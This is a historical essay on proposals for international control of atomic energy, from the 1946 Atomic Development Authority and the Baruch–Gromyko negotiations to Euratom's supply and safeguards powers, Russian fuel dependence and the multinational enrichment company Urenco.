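The Authority would keep legal ownership of the uranium and thorium it mined and the fissile material it made. A state that wanted a research reactor would submit the design, obtain a licence and lease the denatured fuel. Licences for power reactors would follow some years later, when the Authority had made enough fuel. Barnard and colleagues described an Authority that would deal with governments and not directly with their companies or universities. The lease would give the Authority's staff a right to enter the building. It would also give the Authority some leverage, since a power reactor uses up its fuel and the operator could lawfully get more only from the Authority.

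Much of the inspection would have looked like ordinary technical cooperation. Scientists from the Authority would inspect the licensed research reactors while working at them. Its engineers would visit power reactors more often, mainly to advise the operators. The only systematic large-scale inspection would be of raw materials. Geologists would survey the world's deposits, with the right to return to any region when new knowledge required it. The consultants hoped the geologists would need less access as they ruled areas out.

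The procedure for a suspected secret plant was much weaker. The Authority might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the government to admit inspectors. A government with something to hide could have used the hearing to gain time and then refused. A refusal would have been suspicious, but harder to interpret than an illegal mine, since the government might be protecting an unrelated military secret. The consultants admitted that the idea raised many questions and needed further study.

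The Authority would recruit its staff internationally, giving much weight to a fair distribution among countries. Barnard and colleagues expected this, along with the constant dealings over licences, to help governments keep in touch with its work. The Authority would formally be a subsidiary agency of the United Nations, with its own charter and a UN organ to oversee it. The consultants did not say who would sit on a governing board, how its members would vote, or how states would share the costs, because they considered it premature to settle such questions before international talks. They also left open how to punish violators and whether a great power could veto the punishment, which became central issues when Baruch took the plan to the United Nations.

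### The transition

The United States already had bombs, plants, stocks and practical experience, and would have to give up or share all of them. Barnard and colleagues expected its lead to shrink greatly within five to twenty years in any case. They fixed only the beginning of the schedule. The Authority had to gain control of raw materials before taking on its other large tasks, but it could set up laboratories and plan its plants in the meantime. Governments would negotiate the order of the later steps.

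The United States would also release its secrets gradually. In the letter that accompanied the report, Acheson's committee proposed first giving UN delegates and national legislatures only what they needed to judge the plan. The Authority would get most of the remaining science when it was set up, and industrial know-how when it was ready to run plants. It would not need to know how to build a bomb until it took over weapons research at the end. The committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a well-equipped rival's five-year bomb programme by up to a year.

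The plan required the United States to stop making bombs at some stage but set no date. Existing American plants would stay on American soil throughout, so that the country would still be in a favourable position if the system collapsed midway. This was meant to reassure Americans, but other governments had reason to see it as a danger. They would have to admit the Authority's geologists while the United States still had its bombs. The Soviet Union later objected to this order of steps.

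The General Assembly had instructed the UN Atomic Energy Commission to work in separate stages, each of which should build confidence before the next began. The consultants left the sequence to negotiators because it would not affect how well the finished system worked, but they conceded that it might determine whether governments accepted the system.

The consultants also misjudged how much time there was, or at least left it very uncertain. Wu reports that Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two members of Acheson's committee, had guessed in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need three or four years to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, another member, thought twenty years more likely. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The consultants expected the Authority to take years to reach full operation, so the American monopoly might have ended before the transfer was complete.

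### What depended on denaturing

The report's account of denatured fuel soon needed correcting. On 9 April 1946, twelve days after publication, the Department of State (1946) issued a statement by twelve scientists from the bomb project, including Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, two of the five consultants. They still thought denaturing would probably help, but said that a control system based on it alone could not be safe. In some cases, they wrote, a state could make a weapon from denatured material, though a far less effective one.

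The scientists also reconsidered how much time denaturing would provide. A state that had to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably need between one and three years. A state that already had a plant would need only some months. They therefore warned against counting on even a year without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed. The safety of denatured fuel thus depended on finding hidden plants, and the Authority's powers were weakest for that task.

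A later weapons test provided further evidence against relying on denatured plutonium. In 1977 the United States disclosed that it had successfully tested a bomb in 1962 using reactor-grade plutonium, the mixture of isotopes that power reactors normally produce. Jones (2013), in *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium...*, notes that the government released few facts about the test and that the details are highly controversial. It is therefore unclear how closely the material resembled plutonium from a typical commercial reactor. Nuclear Policy 101 nevertheless concludes that reactor-grade plutonium is usable in weapons, and adds that several scientists who advised the consultants knew in 1946 that denaturing could not guarantee safety.

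Parts of the design would still work without denaturing. The Authority would still own the mines and run the enrichment and plutonium plants, and it would still be illegal for anyone else to do so. Tracers would still be harmless. A single small research reactor would contain too little material to be dangerous, although a state might try to combine the fuel from many of them.

Licensed power reactors would be much harder to justify. Barnard and colleagues had called them "more marginal" than the other safe activities, and had allowed states to run them largely because the fuel was denatured. If a state can make bombs from denatured plutonium, a reactor that holds large amounts of it fails the consultants' test. Denatured uranium gives better protection, because a violator would have to enrich it first, but reactors that run on it also produce plutonium. The Authority might then have had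 to operate nearly all atomic power instead of about half, which would have brought the plan close to the total monopoly that the consultants thought would be hard to live under. States would also have had much less to gain from joining, since they could no longer run their own power reactors.

Strategic balance also depended on denaturing, though less heavily. The expected delay after a seizure was based on the Authority having denatured or diluted its stocks wherever it could. If the seized material was already usable, a government that had prepared a weapon in advance might need only days to complete it. Small stocks would still limit the number of bombs it could make at first, but other states could no longer count on a year to respond.

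## The Baruch negotiations: punishment, the veto and the order of steps

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, a body of twelve states that had to propose ways to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. He gave his own answers to the questions the consultants had left open about punishment, the veto and American disarmament.

Baruch was a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents of both parties. Truman chose him largely because Congress trusted him. According to Wu, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee agreed to skip the confirmation hearing after Baruch promised in writing not to conclude a treaty or reveal secrets unless safeguards were in place. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the March report and took most of his advisers from banking. Acheson's committee and Lilienthal's consultants declined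 to serve under him, partly because they wanted to remain free to oppose him.

### What Baruch changed

Baruch kept the Atomic Development Authority and its sole right to run enrichment and plutonium plants, but he weakened its control over mining. The consultants had wanted the Authority to run every uranium mine. Baruch said only that it should bring the world's uranium and thorium under its "dominion", with controls that would vary from deposit to deposit. Zaidi and Dafoe think he may have wanted to protect private business. In December the commission agreed that the Authority need not own mines at all. The original design was simpler in this respect, because any uranium mine outside the Authority's control would have proved a breach. If companies may mine uranium lawfully, inspectors again have to trace where the ore goes.

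His main addition was punishment. In Baruch's speech he listed five offences for which the treaty should fix penalties:

1. possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
2. illegally possessing or separating material fit for a bomb;
3. seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or licensed;
4. wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
5. setting up or running a dangerous project without a licence, or in breach of one.

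Baruch did not say what the penalties would be or who would carry them out. Governments could make the penalties as severe as they liked, provided punishment was as immediate and certain as possible. He also suggested holding individuals responsible, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes his proposal as automatic punishment and notes that it went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. The consultants had expected other states to protect themselves in the months after a violation, but Baruch wanted the treaty to commit them to act.

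He was also more definite about American disarmament. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its know-how, but only after governments had agreed on a system of control, put it into effective operation and set punishments for breaking its rules. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the opposite order.

| | Consultants, March 1946 | Baruch, 14 June | Gromyko, 19 June |
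|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The Authority runs them | The Authority controls them in varying ways | States keep them |
| Enrichment and plutonium plants | The Authority runs them | The Authority runs them | States keep them |
| American bombs | Given up at an unspecified stage | Given up once control works | Destroyed within three months |
| Punishment | Left open | Certain penalties for five offences | National laws, with UN sanctions to be studied |
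| Veto | Left open | None for violators | Stays |

### Whether the veto mattered

Under the UN Charter, each of the Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could veto the punishment of itself or an ally. Baruch wanted an exception for atomic energy alone. He argued that governments had renounced weapons before without guarantees, and that nobody would trust another such promise. He also worried about delay, and told the commission, "The bomb does not wait upon debate." He estimated that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb in twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

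Several prominent Americans thought Baruch was wrong to fight over the veto. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if the control system collapsed, cooperation in the United Nations would collapse too, and a veto would then make little difference. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, argued that once states had ratified the treaty, they could respond to a violation however they thought necessary, including by declaring war. An unnamed insider in Papers Past's *ATOMIC POWER*, a newspaper article of January 1947, said more bluntly that the discovery of a secret bomb plant would itself begin the war, and that it would be no time to "fuss round with formalities".

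The critics were right about violations by a great power. However the Security Council voted, punishing the Soviet Union would have meant a general war, for which the United States was badly prepared. According to figures collected by Zaidi and Dafoe, the United States had about seven atomic bombs at the end of 1946 and 13 a year later. It had demobilised most of its forces, and its planners did not know where many of their targets were.

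The argument is weaker for a small violator with a powerful ally. The ally's veto might have stopped the other members from acting together, since few of them would have wanted to act without UN approval. The argument is also weaker for the minor offences on Baruch's list. No government would go to war because another had obstructed a team of geologists, so enforcement would have depended mostly on the formal procedure.

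The minor offences also help explain why the Soviet Union cared about the veto rule, which American critics considered meaningless. The United States and its allies had a majority in the Security Council, and without a veto they could have convicted the Soviet Union of wilful interference after any quarrel with the Authority's staff. Andrei Vyshinsky, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, later called the proposed agency a trust that the United States would dominate through a majority it could always count on, according to a parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand.

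Baruch's demand therefore offered the United States little extra protection and gave the Soviet Union a reasonable ground for refusal. A State Department memorandum of late June, published by the Office of the Historian (1946), had already called it unwise to take up enforcement before the commission had discussed what the Authority would do. By then Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto on punishment was essential, which made it hard for him to drop the demand.

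### Who had to show its cards first

The dispute over the order of steps went back to the Moscow conference of December 1945. Wu reports that the Soviet Union agreed there that the commission should proceed by stages, mainly in exchange for close ties between the commission and the Security Council. Baruch kept the stages, which suited the United States, but asked the Soviet Union to give up the veto. The veto was probably the main reason the Soviet Union had wanted those ties.

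One of the Authority's earliest tasks under Baruch's plan would be a complete survey of the world's uranium and thorium. Wallace objected to this in a letter to Truman on 23 July. He compared the negotiations to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of how far Soviet scientists had got and of what uranium and thorium the country had. The United States, he argued, held bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and bases across half the globe, but wanted to see both Soviet cards immediately before deciding whether to go on playing.

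If the United States had left after the survey, it would have kept its bombs and learned where the Soviet ore was, while the Soviet Union would have gained almost nothing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". The survey could also have supplied targets for an attack on the Soviet programme, an acute case of the transparency–security trade-off. *Pravda* asked why the Americans would be free to keep making bombs for most of the transition.

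In *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, which reproduces much of his letter, Wallace (1946) asked Truman to imagine the positions reversed, with a Soviet bomb, Soviet 10,000-mile bombers and Soviet bases within a thousand miles of the American coast. He wanted a treaty that set out a definite sequence of events, but did not propose that the United States disarm first. Baruch had already said that the charter should either fix the stages or provide a way of moving between them, and he called Wallace's account "misinformation or complete distortion". The notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt* record Wallace's reply that Baruch's inflexibility had caused the impasse. By then Truman had demanded Wallace's resignation, on 20 September, two days after the letter became public.

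American officials had serious reasons for wanting safeguards to come before disclosure and disarmament. Information cannot be taken back. A 1946 policy memorandum published by the Office of the Historian warned that any disclosure would help other countries catch up, and concluded that the United States should reveal only as much as the agreed safeguards justified. If the United States had destroyed its bombs first and the Soviet Union had then refused to admit inspectors, Washington would have lost its main counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe.

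A fixed timetable would have removed some of the uncertainty, but either side could still have walked out when it suited them. The usual remedy is to exchange concessions of equal value in small steps. That was hard in 1946 because the two sides had such different things to give up, such as American bombs and maps of Soviet uranium deposits, and nobody could say how their values compared.

### The Gromyko Plan

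Gromyko proposed a convention that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require their destruction within three months. Each member would pass laws to punish violators. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information, and another would study how to make states comply, including by sanctions. The Security Council's veto would apply throughout.

The plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone had agreed how to check that other states were not making them. The penalties were weaker still, because if a government decided to build a bomb, its own courts would have had to punish the people who carried out its orders. A historian whom Wu quotes thought that Gromyko's proposals "really constituted no plan at all" and that Soviet statements about control were deliberately vague.

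The American ambassador reported in a telegram that Soviet newspapers had printed most of Gromyko's speech but nothing yet about the contents of Baruch's (Smith, 1946, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*). They did mention that Australia, Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico supported the American proposals.

In July Gromyko told the commission that his government could not accept the American plan either as a whole or in separate parts. He said the kind of inspection Baruch wanted was incompatible with state sovereignty. That autumn the commission's scientific committee found no technical reason to think effective control impossible. The Soviet member of the committee called its conclusions hypothetical, because most of the information behind them came from the United States and was incomplete.

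### What Stalin and Molotov wanted

*The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020), by the historian David Holloway, explains cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, about Soviet policy in the last months of 1946. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and Lavrentii Beria that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to reject all verification. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The next day Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan at the General Assembly as a device for keeping the American monopoly.

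On 7 November Molotov reported that the Americans were criticising the Soviet proposals for including nothing on control. To answer this criticism, he suggested adding a call for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved the change two days later. This was a real concession but a limited one, since the inspectors would have worked under a council in which the Soviet Union had a veto. The cables contain little sign that either man expected or wanted an agreement.

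Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up American bombs either. A recollection made so long afterwards is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the programme and the cables. The evidence does not show how Stalin would have responded to an earlier, more generous offer, since he never received one.

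### The vote and the end of the talks

The commission adopted its first report, including the ban on the veto, on 30 December 1946. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and that Gromyko again objected to the loss of the veto. When Truman accepted Baruch's resignation a few days later, he called the result a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. The majority could not put the plan into effect without the Soviet Union, the country the plan was chiefly meant to restrain.

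The council sent the matter back to the commission in March 1947. A second report that September worked out much that the consultants had left vague. The treaty would set out how to distribute plants and stockpiles among countries, and inspectors looking for a secret plant would sometimes need a warrant from a national or international court. The commission rejected twelve amendments that the Soviet Union had proposed to the first report. The Soviet Union would accept periodic inspection of declared plants but not inspectors permanently stationed in its territory, and it offered almost nothing on secret plants. It later moved away from its position that disarmament should come first and proposed concluding the ban and the control agreement at the same time. This brought the two sides closer on the order of steps but not on who would run the plants.

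In May 1948 the commission reported an impasse. The Soviet Union vetoed its reports in the Security Council that summer, and in the autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6 in a non-binding resolution. The Assembly suspended the commission's work in November 1949. According to the US Department of Energy's history, OSTI's *international control*, the Baruch Plan had no prospect of adoption by early 1947 and the later debate was only token.

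### Why the talks failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes and removing any one would probably not have produced an agreement. They also warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock might have changed the outcome. Better negotiators could have done more about some of these causes than others.

The plan's design faults were the easiest to correct. Baruch could have dropped his demand on the veto with little loss to American security, and he could have offered an early halt to bomb production in return for the uranium survey. Inspection was a harder problem, because any search thorough enough to satisfy the United States would have opened the Soviet Union to foreigners while its government was hiding both its atomic plants and the country's postwar weakness.

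Mistrust between the two governments was growing for reasons that had little to do with atomic energy, including disputes over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran. In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada turned many Americans against sharing anything. The Soviet government expected the United States to control any international body in practice. No charter for the Authority could have settled these quarrels, and they led each side to assume the worst about the other's proposals.

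American domestic politics narrowed the choice further. Truman needed a negotiator whom Congress would accept, and he chose Baruch, who was at most weakly committed to reaching an agreement. During the same months, Congress was debating who should control atomic energy at home. The debate split supporters of international control along party lines and took up much of the time of the scientists lobbying for it. Public opinion was also inconsistent. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long.

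Oppenheimer thought Soviet non-cooperation was an essential but incomplete explanation for the plan's failure. As Summerscales recounts, he regarded the Baruch Plan as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", and blamed the United States for never approaching the Soviet leadership directly. The Soviet evidence suggests that a direct approach would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only if history had been very different, for example if Stalin had died in 1945 or the two countries had been equally armed. That seems right for the full monopoly. A smaller agreement, such as one to exchange scientific information with limited inspection, might have needed less trust, but it would not have stopped either country from building bombs.

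### Confidence in a long American lead

Baruch and his advisers could accept failure because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. General Groves mostly kept to his forecast that a Soviet bomb was twenty years away. A secret American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, told Baruch that the Russians did not know much about atomic energy.

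Groves was confident partly because the United States and Britain were secretly trying to corner the world's uranium through a body called the Combined Development Trust. Their most valuable source was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, whose ore was typically 65 per cent uranium. In December 1945 Groves claimed that the Trust controlled 97 per cent of the world's uranium output and 65 per cent of its thorium supply. He believed that the Soviet Union had only poor ore, which it could not use quickly without a revolution in extraction techniques.

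This was supply denial on a very large scale, carried out while Baruch was proposing to put the same ore under international control. Discussing raw materials openly risked exposing it. The secrecy also protected Groves's forecast from criticism. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard believed the Soviet Union could get good ore and build a bomb fairly soon, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing the point properly.

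The Soviet test of August 1949 proved Groves wrong about both the date and the uranium. It came at about the time Bush and Conant had expected. Groves's figure of 97 per cent described the mines then in production and was little guide to the deposits a determined government might open or rework. One of the few other rich sources then known was at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia, well within reach of Soviet influence. Cornering the market also does little to stop a buyer who needs only a fixed amount for a first bomb and will pay almost any price.

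Espionage helped the Soviet programme, though historians disagree about how much time it saved. The official American history of the bomb project, which Groves had supported publishing, also helped. The Soviet secret police translated it and printed 30,000 copies.

The error mattered to the negotiations because it made having no agreement look much safer for the United States than it was. A government that expected to lose its monopoly in 1949 would have had more reason to offer an early halt to bomb production, but also more reason to consider attacking the Soviet plants while it still could. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum requiring the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. Zaidi and Dafoe think credible intelligence about the Soviet programme might have made a preventive strike a realistic option.

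## Euratom: a nuclear monopoly that exists in law

Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the *Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)* (CVCE, 1957) on 25 March 1957, more than seven years after the UN talks on atomic control had ended. The treaty took effect on 1 January 1958 and gave Euratom several of the powers that the American consultants had wanted for their Authority. Euratom now has the same members as the European Union (EU) and shares its institutions. The European Commission runs it, and national ministers in the Council vote on the larger questions.

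The founders mainly wanted energy. The European Office of Cyprus' *60 years of European nuclear research* recounts that their coal reserves were dwindling and that the Suez crisis of 1956 had just interrupted oil deliveries from the Middle East. They therefore wrote a treaty to make nuclear industries grow quickly, and left states and companies free to build their own reactors and enrichment plants. The treaty gives a Euratom agency the exclusive right to conclude contracts to supply nuclear material, whereas the 1946 design would have reserved the enrichment and plutonium plants themselves.

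### Research, supply and ownership

The current text, the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), provides for a Joint Nuclear Research Centre, which carries out Euratom's own research programmes and maintains common standards of measurement. The Council must approve the programmes unanimously, for up to five years at a time. National laboratories may work on the same subjects. The Commission can ask to see their plans and advise against duplication, but it cannot stop the work, so Euratom's research side resembles CERN more than a monopoly.

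The Supply Agency has two rights over uranium and thorium ores, the materials refined from them, and special fissile material (essentially plutonium and enriched uranium). One, the right of option, obliges producers in the member states to offer the Agency their output before they use, transfer or store it. If the Agency declines, the producer may process the material and offer it again, or sell it abroad with the Commission's permission on terms no better for the buyer than those the Agency was offered. Special fissile material can leave the Community only through the Agency.

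The second is the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts for material from inside or outside the Community. The drafters intended the Agency to work like a clearing house. Users would report what they needed and producers what they could sell, and the Agency would match the two. If orders exceeded supply, it would share out the material in proportion to the orders. The Commission appoints the Agency's head and can veto its decisions.

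These rights serve equal access more than restraint. The Agency must fill every order unless a legal or material obstacle prevents it, and may not favour one lawful use over another. If the Agency cannot deliver within a reasonable time, or can do so only at excessive prices, the Commission must let users buy directly from abroad for a year, but may object to particular contracts.

Euratom has legal title to special fissile material but leaves nearly all the economic benefits of ownership to the user. Under Article 86 the Community owns all such material that is subject to its safeguards, including material that companies make or import. The company holding the material has an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to its other treaty obligations, and bears any gain or loss in its value. The Agency records the Community's title in a special account. National law determines who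 owns the plants. By contrast, the Authority proposed in 1946 would have leased fuel to reactor operators and kept real control over it.

### Inspectors and sanctions

Euratom's inspectors have much stronger powers than its research centre. Operators must declare the basic technical features of their installations and keep records of all their material. The Commission employs the inspectors and consults a state only before an inspector's first assignment there. After that, the treaty gives the inspector access at all times to every place, record and person dealing with the material, as far as the checks require. The state may send officials to accompany the inspector, but they must not delay the work.

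If someone refuses entry, the Commission can ask the president of the Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. If that would take too long, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards. The 1946 consultants had only a rough idea of how a court might handle such a refusal.

The Commission can punish a company that breaks the safeguards rules in four ways, in order of severity:

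1. a warning;
2. withdrawal of financial or technical assistance;
3. up to four months under an administrator whom the Commission and the national government choose together;
4. withdrawal of some or all of the company's nuclear material.

The Commission used the third step in 1990, when it put a German fuel manufacturer, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under administration for four months. The fourth step would shut down most nuclear businesses subjected to it. Community ownership probably makes that step easier to justify, since the Commission would be reclaiming the Community's own property. An appeal suspends any of these sanctions unless the Court orders immediate enforcement.

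None of the four sanctions applies to a government. If a member state tolerates a violation, the Commission can set it a deadline and then take it to the Court. Euratom also has no police, so it relies on national authorities to carry out any order to surrender material. This enforcement system is therefore well suited to dealing with a careless company in a cooperative country, but poorly suited to stopping a government that has decided to cheat.

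### The defence exemption

Euratom's inspectors check that nobody diverts material from its declared use, so a government that openly declares a military purpose does not violate the safeguards by pursuing it. Under the 1946 rule, by contrast, an unauthorised plant was a breach whatever its purpose. Article 84 exempts material from Euratom inspection once a state is specially processing it for defence or has placed it in a military establishment. Community ownership ends at the same point, because it covers only material under safeguards.

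France was developing nuclear weapons when it joined, and it tested its first bomb in February 1960, two years after the treaty took effect. It would hardly have signed without the exemption. The Court later read the exemption broadly, holding in *Commission v United Kingdom* (2005) that the treaty does not apply to military uses of nuclear energy at all. The case concerned a reactor that the Royal Navy had used for training.

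### How users came to negotiate for themselves

The Supply Agency began work on 1 June 1960, according to the Euratom Supply Agency's *Legal basis*. By then the Commission had relaxed the clearing-house system. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of 14. 12. 1971 — Case 7/71* (1971) describes a regulation of 5 May 1960 that let buyers of natural uranium deal directly with a supplier of their choice. They had to follow the Agency's general conditions and send it the contract. If the Agency did not object within eight days, it was legally treated as having concluded the contract. A contract made without this step was void.

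The drafters had expected a shortage of uranium, but a surplus appeared on the world market, so the Agency had little need to ration supplies. But the US Atomic Energy Commission was almost the only seller of enriched uranium, and it wanted to know the name of each user and the purpose of each purchase. With no competing offers to balance, the Agency mostly supervised deliveries under a 1958 agreement between Euratom and the United States, and surveyed users' needs before the Community asked for larger quantities.

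National industrial policies divided the members further. Most preferred cheap American fuel, but France did not want to depend on a foreign monopoly and built its own enrichment plant. France told the Court that its partners had chosen "dumping" prices over the steady supply it could offer. The Commission replied that the French plant served a military programme, and that it had turned down a French offer of enriched uranium in 1959 because of the price. Both accounts may be true, since a plant built for weapons can also sell its surplus as reactor fuel.

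### France's refusal and the 1971 judgment

Article 76 of the treaty allowed the Council to confirm or replace the supply rules after seven years. That period ended on 31 December 1964, and the Council had done neither. France concluded that the rules had lapsed. In November 1965 its government told French companies that the rules no longer applied, according to the Advocate General's opinion published by lagen.nu.

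France's atomic energy commission then traded without the Agency. It bought 3,555 kg of slightly enriched uranium from Germany, plutonium from Canada and another 116 kg of plutonium from the Italian electricity company. It also supplied about 2,000 kg of enriched uranium to an Italian research body. The Commission's supervisory department discovered the deals in 1968. The Commission complained in 1969 and sued in March 1971.

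In Case 7/71, France argued that the supply rules had never been more than a formality. It claimed that the Agency had never used even its reduced power to reject a contract, and that France's conduct had not harmed any other member. The Court did not accept that either point mattered. The members had created a Community of unlimited duration and transferred real powers to it, so they could take those powers back only through an express provision of the treaty. Market conditions might make the supply rules less necessary for a while, but the rules remained binding. The Court also held that a member could breach them without harming anybody.

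The Court ruled that France had broken the treaty and ordered it to pay costs, although it dismissed a lesser complaint about missing annual reports. It could not fine France or cancel the deals. The ruling came nearly seven years after France first announced its position. France's partners could tolerate that delay because none of them feared a French attack. In a monopoly meant to stop a rival from arming, the same delay would have been far longer than the breakout time the 1946 consultants had hoped for.

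The judgment preserved the Agency's powers, and later rulings gave it wide discretion in using them. In the 1990s the European courts rejected a claim by a Portuguese mining company, Empresa Nacional de Urânio, that the Agency had to secure a market for the company's uranium ahead of imports. The Agency had also barred a German power company, Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems, from buying uranium from the former Soviet Union, because it wanted to limit dependence on that region. The courts upheld that decision, confirming that the Agency could enforce its power to refuse a contract, which France had described as unused.

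### What works among states that trust one another

The Euratom Supply Agency's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) puts the EU's civil nuclear material at more than 539,000 tonnes, with 99.94 per cent of it under Euratom safeguards and no diversion from peaceful uses. Euratom's inspectors do much of their work jointly with the IAEA, which applies its own safeguards in the same countries. In 2024 EU institutions reached political agreement on an updated safeguards regulation.

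This record depended on the founders' relations with one another as well as on the treaty. The six were military allies, so a Belgian government had little reason to worry that an inspector might pass the layout of a fuel factory to Germany. The trade-off between transparency and security was mild except for France's weapons, which the treaty kept off limits to inspectors. Euratom shows that states can live for decades with an international inspectorate that enters almost at will, but it offers much less evidence that the United States and the Soviet Union could have done the same in 1946.

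The Agency has 17 staff, according to the European Union's *Euratom Supply Agency (ESA)*. It processed 259 contracts, amendments and notifications in 2024 and 266 in 2025. Its staff is large enough to review contracts that others negotiate, but too small to buy and distribute all the nuclear fuel in the EU.

### Russian fuel

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave the Agency's dormant powers a new purpose. Russia was a major supplier of uranium, conversion (turning uranium into the gas that enrichment plants use) and enrichment. Several eastern members also ran Soviet-designed reactors that depended on Russian fuel assemblies. The table combines figures from the Euratom Supply Agency's *Market observatory* with earlier ones from Nuclear Engineering International and from vaee's *The European Union reduces its dependency on nuclear fuel supply from Russia*.

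| Russian share of deliveries to the EU | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 23% | 16% | 16% |
| Conversion | 26% | 22% | 24% |
| Enrichment | 38% | 24% | 23% |

Most of the decline came in 2024, and in 2025 the quantities Russia delivered rose again in all three categories. The Agency contributed mainly through persuasion. It advised companies to diversify and build up stocks, and its annual report describes a growing number of negotiations over the terms of contracts that looked vulnerable to political risk. By the end of 2025 EU power companies held 42,522 tonnes of uranium, enough on average for more than three reloads of their reactors. Companies have good reason to listen to the Agency because they need its signature, but fear of losing Russian deliveries would have encouraged them to diversify anyway, and the figures cannot separate the two causes.

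The power of refusal has proved much harder to use systematically. In May 2025 the Commission published a plan to end Russian energy imports. The plan was to restrict new contracts for Russian uranium and enriched uranium that need the Agency's signature, but the energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, told reporters in June that gas would come first. *EU to present plan to phase out Russian nuclear imports in September* (Rinaldi, 2025) reported that officials had finished the proposal and were waiting for a better political moment. In August 2026 de Briant (2026) wrote that the promised measures had "never materialized".

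By then Jørgensen had set a new deadline, telling members of the European Parliament in June that a regulation would follow before the end of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Dan Jørgensen announces ‘REPowerEU’ regulation for nuclear sector by end of year* (2026). In early December a Commission spokeswoman would say only that work was continuing, Kunitsyna (2026) reported for the Russian state broadcaster Vesti.

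Member governments are one obstacle. EU officials told Reuters (2026) that there was little support for an early ban, and that Slovakia, Hungary and France would probably oppose it. France bought 39 per cent of its imported enriched uranium from Russia in 2025. Another obstacle is enrichment capacity. The Agency judged in 2024 that Western plants could not meet demand without services from countries such as Russia, and that replacing the missing capacity could take several years. The head of Urenco, a European enrichment company, said in 2026 that Western firms could cover short-term demand if the EU imposed a ban, though his company would gain from one. The Agency must guarantee regular supplies to every user, so it cannot lightly refuse contracts while Western capacity is in doubt.

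The Agency's monopoly also has a gap in enrichment, where Russia is strongest. Under Article 75, a power company that sends its own uranium abroad for processing and gets it back need only notify the Agency. The Commission can block such a deal if the work would be inefficient, unsafe or wasteful of material, but the article does not mention dependence on a hostile supplier. In 2006, in a case involving Industrias Nucleares do Brasil, the Court of Justice confirmed that enrichment counts as processing. The Agency could therefore refuse to sign any new contract for Russian uranium and still be unable to stop European companies from having their own uranium enriched in Russia.

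## Shared uranium enrichment in return for giving up national plants

An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so the 1946 plan would have reserved all enrichment for one authority. Later governments instead offered countries a share in a joint plant, or a guarantee of fuel, in return for having no plant of their own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows national plants under inspection, so a country could refuse. In deciding, it had to judge whether the fuel would still arrive after a dispute with the suppliers.

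The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), by an independent group of experts, judges such arrangements by how well they prevent the spread of weapons and how well they assure supply. The group thought that an arrangement could seldom achieve either aim fully, and that achieving both was harder still. Part of the difficulty is that putting a plant in another country makes it harder for a government to misuse, but also leaves that government unable to make it deliver.

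### Urenco and the designs that A. Q. Khan took

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in the Treaty of Almelo, signed in March 1970, to develop enrichment centrifuges together. Their company, Urenco, sells its services to power companies around the world. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of it, and two German power companies share the rest. A joint committee of the three governments oversees the technology and decides unanimously, so any one government can block a transfer. The arrangement also gave West Germany access to enrichment without a purely national plant, and Urenco did not open a plant in West Germany until 1985.

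The IAEA's experts cited Urenco as evidence that multinational enrichment can work. They argued that overseeing technology and staff closely and dividing expertise among countries could make it extremely difficult for one partner to break out alone. No partner has tried to, but the three are allies and Britain already had the bomb, so Urenco's history is weak evidence of how the arrangement would hold among rivals.

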